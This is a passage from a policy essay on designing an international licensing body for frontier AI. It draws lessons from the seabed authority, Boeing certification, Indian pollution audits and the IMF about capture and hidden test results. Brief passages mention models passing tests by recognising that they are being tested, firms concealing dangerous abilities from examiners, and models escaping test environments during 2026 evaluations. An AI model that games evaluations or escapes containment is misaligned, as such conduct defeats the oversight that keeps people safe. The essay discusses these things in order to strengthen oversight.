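Outsiders sometimes write rules that nobody can follow. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act in 2021 required the data used for high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete", a standard no large dataset can meet. After many objections, including from industry, the final law requires this only "to the best extent possible". An impossible rule can be worse than a modest one because officials have to ignore most breaches and can then choose whom to punish.

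The European Commission also argues that turning law into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that private firms are the main users of those specifications. In frontier AI, an independent expert may never have trained a model as large as those the standard covers. If the examiners wrote a test that a model could pass by recognising that it was being tested, the firms' engineers might be the first to notice the flaw.

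This is a strong case for involving engineers, but not in every decision. Engineers can judge how accurately a test measures hacking ability, but how much hacking ability the public should tolerate is a political choice. *Internet Policy Review*'s *Standardised bias?* describes this difficulty for CEN and CENELEC, which lawmakers have left to resolve contested questions about bias. The committees arguably lack the legitimacy to decide such questions themselves, and if they wait for the interested parties to agree, that agreement may never come. A licensing body's board should therefore set the acceptable level of danger first and ask the committee only how to measure it.

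### Safeguards

#### Paying people to take part

The EU already pays for some balance among the interests represented in standards work. In an average year it gives about €1.37 million to the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 to an environmental coalition, €366,000 to ETUC and €1.65 million to Small Business Standards. These sums cover all their standards work, not just AI. With this support, Small Business Standards leads the JTC 21 group that drafts the risk and quality standards, and ANEC has experts in every working group. One convenor listed in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is a fellow of StandICT, an EU-funded programme that supports European experts in standards work. The environmental coalition, however, mostly just monitors the AI drafts.

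These groups still report that the work takes too long and costs too much. Letting them comment online is a cheap improvement, and CEN (2025) reports that 31 of its national members (91.2 per cent) offered this. But a comment is a poor substitute for a seat when the group writing the standard has 1,300 comments to go through. The example body could pay 30 independent experts $150,000 a year each for $4.5 million, just over 2 per cent of its budget. C, D and E should choose most of these experts, as they should fill their own reserved seats on the board.

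#### Declaring interests

JTC 21's participants promise not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information that isn't in the official minutes. Corporate Europe Observatory asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups and complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. The Commission replied on 12 February 2026, according to the Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). The Ombudsman's case page still listed the inquiry as open in late June.

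The Commission replied that experts in its own groups must have no conflict of interest, and that applying the same rule to JTC 21 would exclude every AI provider. That is a good argument against banning people with conflicts of interest, but not against requiring them to disclose those conflicts. A licensing body could let a licensee's engineer draft a test as long as everyone knows who employs her and what shares she holds. Consultants should have to name their clients, because otherwise a firm could hire three of them and they would appear to be independent supporters.

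#### Equal chambers

The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber from well-managed forests, divides its members into economic, environmental and social chambers. Each chamber has a third of the votes, split equally between richer and poorer countries, and a motion needs a majority in all three. A timber company that got 50 friendly firms to join would not increase the economic chamber's share of the votes. This rule would have made the firms Microsoft recruited in Sweden much less useful to it.

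Equal chambers also give industry a veto, so the economic chamber can keep a weak standard in place by refusing every change. Nor do equal chambers do much about enforcement. Forestry companies choose and pay the auditors who inspect them, and Greenpeace International left the council in 2018 because it no longer trusted the certificates to protect forests everywhere. In a licensing body, chambers would work better for drafting standards than for making the final decision. Firms, independent scientists and public-interest groups could each submit a version of a disputed clause to the board, so none could block the others. The treaty would have to specify which chamber consultants and universities with industry grants belong to.

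#### Publishing the drafting history

CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with participating bodies and sell the finished standards. The Commission argues that publishing the preparatory papers would harm the two organisations' commercial interests. A licensing body funded by dues and fees would not have that reason for secrecy. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's core standards, publishes its drafts and mailing lists and lets anyone join. Most of its active participants still work for technology companies, but outsiders can see what each participant asked for.

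The most useful record would show, for each change to a threshold or test, who proposed it, what evidence they gave and who objected. An investigator could then answer the fourth test question without obtaining private letters. Some of the questions used to test models would have to stay secret, because publishing them would help attackers and let firms train their models to pass. Delegates might also make deals in private and bring only the result to the meeting, so every change should require a written reason.

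#### Giving a public body the last word

In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act and found faults in their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together. Later the Commission told the cybersecurity group that its draft was not fit for adoption, and the group began a comprehensive rewrite, according to ETUC. So a public reviewer can get faulty drafts revised if it has enough technical staff and reads them early.

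The European Commission can accept or reject a standard but cannot rewrite its technical content. The AI Act lets it issue its own "common specifications" instead, but it had no plans to do so when it replied to the Ombudsman. A regulator that can only accept or reject a standard is in a poor position when the text is late and the law is about to apply, because rejecting it leaves no standard in place.

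The example body should be able to change any clause, and its staff should write a simple fallback standard before the committee starts. If the committee missed its deadline, the fallback would take effect, so a licensee that preferred no standard would gain nothing by delaying. The fallback should be strict enough that firms want to replace it. However, A and B could use the board's power to change clauses to weaken a standard that the experts had got right. To guard against this, the body could let an ordinary majority make a standard stricter, but also require the support of most members without licensees to loosen one.

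## Assessing applications when the applicant knows most

Examiners who apply a standard to a model know far less about the model than the firm that built it. The firm chose what to test during development, kept or deleted the results, and can limit how much of the system outsiders see. A licensing body with good rules and enough money could still approve a dangerous model because it saw only what the applicant showed it.

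### One application from filing to decision

Suppose a licensee in B plans to train a model with ten times the computation it used for its last one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes what national regulators might come to require at each stage, and the example body would need much the same information. The omissions in the last column and the entire final row are invented.

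| Stage | What the firm files | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The planned run, the abilities and risks it expects, and its plans for testing | A small trial run that showed a dangerous ability |
| During training | Its protections against theft, and reports on how it uses its data centres | A break-in that it hasn't finished investigating |
| Before release | Its own test results, and access for outside testers | Earlier versions that failed |
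| After release | Changes to the model, and any accidents | An update that it considers minor |

The first filing would include a safety case, a structured argument that the training run is acceptably safe. Nuclear power plant operators already submit something similar. Belfield expects this to add little work, because firms would assess the risks of such an expensive run anyway. That is probably true, but it means the examiners would start from a document the firm wrote to convince itself that the run was safe.

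Security is also hard to judge on paper, so examiners would have to visit the data centre and test its defences. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of protection for AI models, and Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company had reached the third, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

Models keep changing after approval. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that developers adjust some of them almost weekly, and recommends regulating the firm instead of the model. A licensing body probably needs to regulate both, since a firm with good procedures can still build something dangerous. The licence would have to define which changes need a new review. Otherwise a firm could win approval for a version without worrying abilities and add them later.

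When the examiners finish, they send the board a recommendation with a summary of their evidence. The summary includes only some of what the firm gave them, and the firm had already chosen what to share.

### How an applicant can shape the finding

A firm can mislead the examiners without lying. Suppose its engineers discover that the model can break into well-defended networks, and they train it to refuse requests to do so. The firm then truthfully reports in its application that the final version completed almost none of the hacking tasks it was tested on. Unless the examiners see the earlier results, they won't know that anyone who gets around the refusals can still use the model to break into those networks.

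Giving testers little time has a similar effect. If they have a 3 per cent chance each day of finding the hidden ability, they have a 26 per cent chance of finding it within ten days and an 84 per cent chance within sixty. The firm can offer only ten days and say that its launch date allows no more, and it may believe this.

A firm can also shop for an evaluator. Suppose four companies offer to test models, and each has a one in five chance of wrongly clearing a model that should fail. If the licensing body picks the evaluator, the model has a 20 per cent chance of passing. If the firm can hire all four and submit only the most favourable report, the chance rises to 59 per cent, assuming the evaluators make mistakes independently. If the firm knows which evaluator is most lenient, it can hire that one alone.

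### The International Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority is the closest existing body to an AI licensing organisation. It controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, and its more than 170 members expect companies to get a contract from it before they explore or mine there. Like an examiner of frontier models, it has to judge the harm from something nobody has yet done on a commercial scale.

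A private company needs a member state to sponsor its application and supervise its work. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, holds exploration contracts through two subsidiaries, one sponsored by Nauru and the other by Tonga. Nauru has about 12,000 people, so it probably could not supervise a deep-sea mining operation closely. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that poor sponsors have the same duties as rich ones, because companies might otherwise look for "sponsoring States of convenience". Members are still discussing how to establish which state effectively controls a contractor, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). An AI developer could likewise register in E and have E's small ministry vouch for it.

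#### How an application passes

The Legal and Technical Commission, 41 experts elected by the Authority's Council, reviews each application and depends heavily on what contractors report. In July 2026 its chair, Sissel Eriksen, told the Council that most contractors were carrying out their plans satisfactorily, but that some had answered questions about their obligations inadequately or not at all. Many had also spent much less on exploration than they had projected, and they blamed the lack of rules for mining. Eriksen asked for more technical support because the commission's workload had grown.

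The *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS*, which revised the seabed chapter of the UN's law of the sea, makes the commission's advice very hard to overturn. The Council has 36 member states and four voting chambers. Three chambers have four members each: large consumers or importers of the minerals, the largest investors in seabed mining, and large exporters. The developing states among the other 24 members form the fourth.

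If the commission recommends an application, the Council must approve it unless two-thirds of the members voting reject it, including a majority in every chamber. So a mine goes ahead if two of the four investor states vote for it, even if the other 34 members vote against it. If the Council takes no decision, the application normally passes after 60 days. If the commission advises against an application, the Council can still approve it by a two-thirds vote, provided that no chamber has a majority against.

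The commission itself votes by simple majority. The International Seabed Authority's *Legal and Technical Commission concludes second part of 31st session* (2026) reports that 30 members attended in person in July 2026. If those 30 had voted on an application for a mine, 16 experts and two governments could have secured its approval.

Industrialised countries obtained these terms in 1994 as a condition for accepting the seabed regime. The agreement even offers a Council seat to the state that had the world's largest economy when the Law of the Sea Convention took effect. That was the United States, which never joined. These privileges are written into the treaty, so they do not count as capture, but they give a mining company reason to concentrate on the commission and a few friendly governments.

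Another clause lets a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract demand that the Council finish the mining rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" a pending application, and members disagree about whether this wording allows the Council to refuse. Nauru made the demand in 2021. The Council missed the deadline in July 2023, but no company has yet applied to the Authority to mine, according to Alberts and Alegría in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*.

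#### Is the Authority too close to its contractors?

In 2022 *The New York Times* reported, based on internal documents, that the Authority's staff began sharing data in 2007 with executives of what became The Metals Company. The data showed where to find some of the most valuable areas that the Authority was holding for developing countries. The company later gained rights to such areas through Nauru and Tonga. The Authority denied doing anything improper.

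In 2023 Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in Germany's economy ministry, accused the Authority's secretary-general, Michael Lodge, of taking sides in the members' debate about how quickly to allow mining. Lodge rejected the accusation as unsubstantiated. Environmental groups also complain that the commission does most of its work in private and that the Authority has never refused an exploration application. That record is suspicious, but exploration does far less damage than mining, and applicants can correct a weak application before the Council votes.

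The members replaced Lodge with the Brazilian oceanographer Leticia Carvalho in August 2024, by 79 votes to 34. Forty-six countries now want a moratorium or a pause on mining. Both developments would be unlikely if contractors controlled the Authority, although contractors may well have had too much influence over its staff.

#### The Metals Company turns to Washington

In March 2025, during a Council meeting, The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary would apply to mine under US law instead. Carvalho warned that unilateral mining would violate international law. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) told Alberts and Alegría that the US government considers mining a freedom of the high seas, subject to reasonable regard for other states' interests.

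The American route has been quicker, though the company still has no permit to mine. President Trump ordered faster reviews in April 2025, and in January 2026 NOAA began letting companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). NOAA first planned to rule on the company's combined application by the end of October but now expects to rule by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). That ruling will only certify the application, and NOAA would still have to prepare an environmental impact statement afterwards.

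NOAA has already certified what seems to be a separate application from the company, for exploration only. Conservation groups sued over it on 30 September. They allege that NOAA published none of the relevant material, including studies of the likely effects, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

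The Authority has few means of retaliating. OceanCare's *ISA meetings fall short* reports that in July 2025 its Council began to investigate whether contractors, including The Metals Company, were meeting their obligations. The company's Nauru and Tonga subsidiaries then took the Authority to the tribunal's seabed chamber over its procedure, and the cases are still open. Other companies have followed The Metals Company in seeking US claims. Alberts and Alegría calculate that US claims in the main Pacific mining zone, granted and pending, now equal about half the area that the Authority has designated there. Some of these claims overlap with areas the Authority has already contracted out or reserved for developing countries.

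The Metals Company would have had little reason to leave a body that it had captured. Its departure shows instead that applicants can go elsewhere, a weakness that an AI licensing body would share. A developer that expected a refusal could move to a state outside the treaty, and unlike a mining company, it wouldn't need access to a particular area of seabed. The trade barriers that Trager and colleagues propose are meant to prevent this, but they would work only if the largest markets took part.

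### Boeing's employees as examiners

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) deals with its shortage of experts by letting a manufacturer's own employees do much of the certification work. It has relied on them for decades. About 1,500 Boeing employees belonged to the unit that acted for the FAA, while the FAA office overseeing them had about 45 staff. When work on the 737 MAX began, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the US transportation department's inspector general.

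Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. After test flights, Boeing had increased how far the software could move the tail stabiliser at a time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not.

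A review by the FAA and nine foreign regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA hadn't known enough about MCAS to assess it properly, partly because Boeing had spread the information over many documents. The reviewers also saw signs that Boeing put undue pressure on its employees who acted for the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, later obtained by a US House committee, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt such pressure.

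The House committee's 2020 report, the harshest, found that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own experts over rudder cable protection on the MAX and lightning protection on Boeing's 787. This comes close to meeting the test for capture, since several decisions went the same way and followed pressure from the firm that benefited. How far delegation itself was to blame is still disputed. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended the delegation system in January 2020 and saw no sign that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would have made it safer.

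Both crashes happened abroad, to airlines from Indonesia and Ethiopia, whose regulators had accepted the American approval. If an AI body certified national regulators, their mistakes would spread to other countries in the same way. The body should find out how much of each regulator's work the applicants do, and retest some models itself.

### Random auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on choosing evaluators comes from a field experiment with polluting factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required such plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. The state could already strip dishonest auditors of their certificates, and no auditor could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants still chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant,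 the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose about half of the plants for the new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
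2. A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These were the "back-checks".
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

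To compare the two systems, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old rules near the end of the second year.

| Comparison | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Gap between auditors and back-checks in the share of all readings within the limit | 29 points | 5 points |

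"Just below" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported 7 per cent of plants as over the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59 per cent. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent.

Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary between plants), or 28 per cent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The reduction was in water pollution, with no clear effect on air pollution. Most of it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the estimate, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

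Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so their separate effects can't be measured. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but that comparison was not randomised. More inspections alone seem to do little. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a companion report by the same researchers, gives preliminary results from a second experiment, in which the state doubled its own inspections from two a year to four and pollution did not fall significantly.

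The most useful finding for a licensing body is that audit firms working under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. Their honesty depended on who chose and paid them, so screening evaluators for good character would miss much of the problem. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state, using software so that neither the regulator nor the auditor can choose who audits which plant.

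Gujarat's case differs from AI in two important ways. Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms and standard instruments for measuring pollution, while few organisations can test a frontier model and they often disagree about how to do it. Gujarat's regulator also punished offenders, cutting off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. Honest reports about frontier models would achieve much less if the licensing body never refused a licence.

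### Who tests frontier models now?

Most outside testing of frontier models before release still depends on the developer's consent. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, work through voluntary agreements with developers. The main exception is the European Union, where the European Commission has had the power since August 2026 to demand access to a general-purpose model and to fine a developer that refuses.

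Taxpayers fund the public institutes, while some private evaluators charge the laboratories. METR, a Californian non-profit, has said that it takes no payment from laboratories for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. An evaluator that takes no payment from a laboratory still needs the laboratory's goodwill to get access to the next model.

Public institutes can test whether a model helps with hacking or biological weapons, and how easily users can get around its safeguards. Governments can also run tests that no private evaluator could. Since 2024, for example, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons has checked Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge, using information the company isn't allowed to see. But an institute that gets a finished model for a few weeks usually can't see the training data or the versions that failed earlier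 tests.

Developers have also shortened the time for testing and controlled what testers publish. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to evaluate its latest models, down from months. In its report on GPT-5 that August, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR received unusually detailed information in return, so accepting this condition may have been worthwhile, but readers can't tell what METR would have published without it.

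In September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the laboratory. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could see failed tests and early versions, which a firm can leave out of its application. But both promises are voluntary, and it is still unclear who will pay the evaluators and whether they can publish without the firm's consent. The six companies that promised the White House to hire external auditors can each choose and pay their own, as factories in Gujarat did before the reform.

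An embedded evaluator may also come to share the outlook of the laboratory's staff. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The experiment gives some reason for hope, since better incentives did change what auditors reported, but those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant. Rotating embedded evaluators every year or so would help, but each would leave just as she had learned how the laboratory works.

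### Safeguards

#### Staff and computers of its own

The FAA's experience suggests that a body which delegates testing still needs enough experts to notice what the applicant left out. It also needs its own computing power, because testers who use the firm's computers depend on the firm for every extra run. Renting 1,000 advanced chips for a year at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost the example body about $26 million, or 13 per cent of its budget. That many chips is far too few to train a frontier model but enough for a great deal of testing.

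Copying the model onto the body's computers would give spies another place to steal it from. For the most capable models, testing inside the firm's data centre would be safer, with the body's staff controlling the software and keeping the records. Either place needs strong isolation, because in several evaluations during 2026, models got out of the test environment and reached outside systems.

Examiners should be able to question the firm's engineers without a manager present, and to see every test the firm ran, including those it abandoned. They should also have a minimum period of access, perhaps 60 days. This period should start only when the firm has supplied everything they asked for, so that a firm in a hurry has a reason to answer quickly.

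#### Drawing evaluators by lot

When the body needs outside evaluators, it should choose them at random, pay them from a common fund and have a second team repeat a fifth of their tests. The second team must test the same version of the model, so the firm would have to keep a copy. As in Gujarat, the fee must cover the full cost of the work.

Choosing evaluators at random is a weak safeguard when few are qualified. If five organisations can do the work and three of them also advise the applicant, it has only two left to win over. The body could enlarge the pool by guaranteeing new evaluators some paid work each year. It could also require evaluators to give up other business with licensees, though some of the best would probably refuse.

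*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* recommends nearly the opposite. Governments would authorise several private bodies to certify developers, and these bodies would compete on cost, methods and standards. Developers who opted in would gain protection from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. Competition could produce better tests than one slow agency would, and the proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. But Gujarat's auditors competed for clients under a regulator that could have withdrawn their certificates, and the price of an audit still fell below the cost of doing one. Competition seems safer if evaluators compete for the licensing body's approval and are then assigned to clients by lottery.

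#### Penalties for leaving things out

A ban on lying would not stop a firm from reporting only its final tests, so the treaty should require applicants to disclose any result a reasonable examiner would want to see. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US Congress imposed a similar duty on aircraft makers to disclose safety-critical information.

Fines alone are unlikely to deter firms from hiding bad results. If hiding a result lets a firm launch early and earn an extra $400 million, and the chance of discovery is one in ten, the fine has to exceed $4 billion to make hiding it unprofitable on average. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and its criminal fine was $244 million.

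The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the AI industry, points to another penalty. The US drug regulator can bar people or companies from the drug industry, sometimes for life, for misconduct such as falsifying records, and it publishes their names. An executive whose own career was at risk might read an application more carefully before signing it. But the threat also gives innocent engineers a reason to write less down, so the body should protect people who promptly report mistakes.

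Harsh penalties against A's largest firm would also provoke A. A smaller penalty could be automatic. If examiners find a serious omission, the review would start over. Losing two months could matter more than a fine to a developer racing its rivals, and A would have no board vote to influence.

#### Refusal as the default

The Seabed Authority's 60-day rule benefits anyone who can stall the Council. A licensing body should reverse it, so that no new model gets a licence without the body's explicit approval. According to the AI Now Institute, the drug regulator's power comes largely from the fact that companies can't sell a drug without its approval.

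A firm's rivals could hold up its application by keeping the examiners short of staff. The body should therefore have to decide by a deadline or publish what is still missing, and the applicant should then be able to ask an independent panel to order a decision. Models already in use need different treatment, because switching one off could disrupt hospitals or banks that rely on it. If the firm applied for renewal on time, the old licence could continue for another 90 days, unless the examiners had found a danger.

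If the board needs a large majority to overturn examiners' findings, that requirement should apply to refusals but not to approvals. The Seabed Authority's rule is the reverse. With only C, D and E voting in the example body, two of them could be enough to reject a model the examiners had recommended, but all three would have to agree to license one the examiners had refused.

#### Published reasons

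The body should publish the reasons for each decision, along with who tested the model, who paid for the testing, how long it took and what access the testers had. Readers could then compare cases. If firms in A regularly got approval after ten days of testing while a newcomer in E waited six months, the body would have to explain the difference. It should also record every case in which a manager overruled an examiner, as the House committee found had happened at the FAA.

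Some details have to stay secret, because a full account of how testers got a model to design a weapon would show others how to do it. The applicant will want to remove much more and call it a trade secret. The body's staff should therefore decide what to cut, and board members that have no licensees should be able to read the uncut version.

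## Checking for capture and correcting it

A licensing body can publish the reasons for every decision and still favour a leading state, because informal pressure, such as a phone call to the director, won't appear in those reasons. The best evidence on this kind of influence comes from the IMF, whose records let researchers compare how it treats countries friendly to the United States with how it treats other borrowers.

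### Influence outside the formal rules

Stone (2008), in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, argues that international organisations have formal rules for ordinary business and informal rules that let the leading state take temporary control when it has urgent interests at stake. The other members tolerate this, as long as it is rare, because it gives the leading state a reason to work through the organisation rather than around it. A powerful state can therefore accept limited voting power. In Stone's account, the United States has given up most of its formal means of control at the IMF but kept decisive influence.

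The United States influences IMF loans mainly through access to them before the board sees them. The IMF's managing director brings each loan to the executive board as a finished package, which the directors can't amend and almost always approve unanimously. Directors don't join the missions that negotiate with borrowers or see the negotiators' confidential instructions. The United States has had more access than these rules seem to allow any member. Its director routinely interviewed the heads of missions to Latin America before and after their trips, and senior US Treasury officials were closely involved in the details of the Mexican, Russian, Indonesian and Korean negotiations.

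#### What the loan records show

Stone tested the theory on IMF records for 96 countries from 1992 to 2002, using American foreign aid as a sign that a country mattered to the US government. Countries that received US aid were 39 per cent more likely to have a loan programme approved. Aid from other rich countries had no discernible effect.

He then counted how many of 19 policy areas each programme's conditions covered. In an average month, conditions in six areas were due for review. Among borrowers with capable governments and serious financial trouble, a one-standard-deviation increase in US aid was associated with conditions in a third fewer areas. Borrowers in less trouble saw no such reduction, which fits the idea that governments ask Washington for favours only when they badly need them. This pattern also makes it less likely that some other trait of aid recipients explains the result,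 since that trait would have to matter only in a crisis.

Still, Washington chooses whom to aid. Temporary seats on the UN Security Council are a better test, because regions often rotate them and they depend less on a country's economy. *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2013) covers 314 loan programmes in 101 countries between 1992 and 2008. Council members averaged 6.6 conditions, a fifth fewer than the 8.3 for other borrowers. Controlling for economic factors and lasting differences between countries widened the gap to about 30 per cent. However, the range of policy areas the conditions covered did not reliably narrow, and counting conditions doesn't measure how harsh each one was.

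Kenya sat on the UN Security Council in 1997 and 1998 and voted with the United States, Britain and France on 126 of 127 resolutions. Its IMF programme at the time averaged two conditions a quarter, while three other Kenyan programmes averaged between 3.75 and 5.25. However, the programme began in March 1996, seven months before Kenya's election to the Council, which weakens the case that the seat led to lighter conditions.

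Other studies find influence at different stages of lending. *Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008), which covered 197 countries, found that Council members were more likely to have an IMF programme at all. *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (Stone, 2004) found that African countries with influential patrons had shorter suspensions when they broke their conditions, although they were suspended more often. A review, *The International Monetary Fund* (Steinwand and Stone, 2007), found substantial evidence of influence at every stage.

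A licensee might also influence an international body by lobbying its own government. Park and Stone, in *Lobbying for Conditionality*, found that IMF programmes tended to contain more financial conditions when American financial firms lobbied in Washington on banking issues, though this is only an association.

#### Is this capture?

The IMF record comes closer to capture than most of the cases from other bodies. The favours recur, benefit particular members and, unlike the American veto, have no basis in the treaty. The means are also known, at least in the large crises. It is unclear, however, whether attaching fewer conditions to a loan departs from the IMF's purpose. Many critics think the conditions did borrowers more harm than good, and if they are right, a lenient programme may have been better.

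Stone's theory also depends on exceptions doing limited harm. A soft loan to an ally wastes some money and makes the next borrower less afraid of the IMF. A licence for a dangerous model could lead to the accident the licensing body exists to prevent, so its members can't safely allow A an occasional favour.

Closing one route to influence doesn't remove A's reason to want the favour. If the treaty reduces A's votes, A will try harder to see draft findings early, and if A can't lend staff, it may pressure the director. Each change makes influence harder to gain and may force A to act where others can see it, but it also makes membership less attractive.

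### When safeguards drive a leading state away

Suppose membership of the example body is worth $5 billion a year to A, but once in ten years the body refuses a licence that A values at $30 billion. A still gains $2 billion a year on average, so it joins. When the refusal comes, obeying it would cost A $30 billion, while leaving would cost only the future gains from membership, about $20 billion over the next ten years. A will therefore leave or threaten to, and the other members can foresee this when they write the treaty.

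The participation problem, Stone argues in *Controlling Institutions*, is that states with attractive alternatives cannot commit to rules that hurt them when they care strongly about the outcome. An organisation that resists such a state risks irrelevance, as the Security Council did when the United States bypassed it over Yugoslavia and Iraq, but if it gives way too often it loses legitimacy, as the IMF has in much of the developing world. Stone expects formal rules to matter more as American power declines, because the United States will have to use its privileges more sparingly.

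Stone thinks members gave the IMF's staff broad authority because the main shareholders agreed on its long-term aims. In this theory, weaker states delegate little where they expect lasting conflict, as in trade, because they fear that a stronger rival will take over the organisation. On AI, the United States and China look much more like trade rivals than like IMF shareholders, so they may agree only to a weak licensing body, with little power for anyone to capture.

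Competition between national regulators makes it easier for firms to leave. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes AI regulation as a game in which a government sets a rule, firms comply or evade it, the government decides whether to enforce it harder, and firms may then withdraw from the market. Because governments also compete for AI investment, firms can play them off against each other. According to the paper, firms exploit the gaps between different national rules or have to build separate products, but attempts to agree on common rules are more likely to produce clubs of like-minded states than a global deal.

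In 2025, Lancieri and colleagues expected fragmentation, with cooperation only where it brought clear economic gains. Their forecast has held up fairly well. Appeals for an international institution followed in autumn 2026, but neither the United States nor China signed the Norwegian-Finnish one. Lancieri and colleagues also warn that countries could harmonise their rules on terms that suit companies. Agreement among many governments therefore does not prove that a standard is independent of industry.

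The treaty can keep A inside in two main ways. It can make leaving more expensive, through the trade barriers that Trager and colleagues propose or the forfeited deposit discussed under funding. It can also offer A an open exception instead of a secret one. World Trade Organization (WTO) members may raise tariffs temporarily against a damaging surge of imports, but they may have to compensate their trading partners. A licensing treaty could let A run a refused model inside its own borders for a year if A published its reasons and other members barred the model from their markets.

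This compromise is uncomfortable because a model running only in A could still attack computer networks in C. The argument for it is that A might run the model anyway, and C can prepare better if it knows. The open exception is worth offering only if A would otherwise leave, and A should have to give up enough to use it that it almost never does.

#### What protects the staff

If formal rules can't fully contain a leading state, the licensing body's staff need other defences. *Making International Institutions Work* (Lall, 2023) examines 54 international institutions and concludes that states pursuing narrow interests threaten the institutions' performance more than wayward officials do. It also finds that written guarantees of independence offer only limited protection, especially against powerful states.

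The three UN food agencies in Rome illustrate his point. They have similar members and governing bodies, yet in donors' evaluations the agricultural development fund ranked 9th of the 54 and the World Food Programme 11th, while the Food and Agriculture Organization ranked 44th. According to Lall, organisations gain real autonomy when their staff work closely with partners outside national governments, who then defend the organisation, and when staff carry out tasks that governments find hard to monitor. *Making International Institutions Work* reports that the World Health Organization became less autonomous and performed worse over time, while the vaccine alliance Gavi improved on both counts.

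Most of these bodies deliver aid or services, few regulate anyone, and donor governments supplied the ratings. A licensing body would also have to choose its partners carefully, because it would work most with its licensees. Universities, public testing institutes, and the hospitals and power companies exposed to cyberattacks would be safer allies.

Lall's second source of autonomy conflicts with some of the safeguards against firms. When governments can't easily see what examiners do, A finds it harder to interfere, but everyone else also finds it harder to notice an examiner doing a favour for a licensee. One compromise is to keep a case confidential from all governments while it is open, and to give the complete file to independent reviewers once the board has decided.

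### Stress-testing a charter

Designers can look for weak points in a draft charter by testing it on an imaginary case. Suppose the example body gives each of its five members one vote, and a licence needs three. All contributions are voluntary, and A pledges $80 million of the $200 million annual budget. A third of the examiners are on loan. The director decides which recommendation goes to the board. A small state might find this charter reassuring, since A has only a fifth of the votes.

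A firm in A now applies for a licence that the staff want to refuse:

1. Six examiners test the model. Four permanent employees conclude that it could help someone shut down a power grid. Two examiners on loan from A's government consider the test unrealistic.
2. One of the two mentions the draft refusal to a colleague at home. A's technology ministry learns of it three weeks before the board does.
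3. A's pledge for the next year is due that month. Its delegate tells the director that the finance ministry is reviewing the payment, and says nothing about the application.
4. The director, who could lose 40 per cent of the budget, asks the team whether conditions on the licence would meet its concerns. The two examiners on loan draft some.
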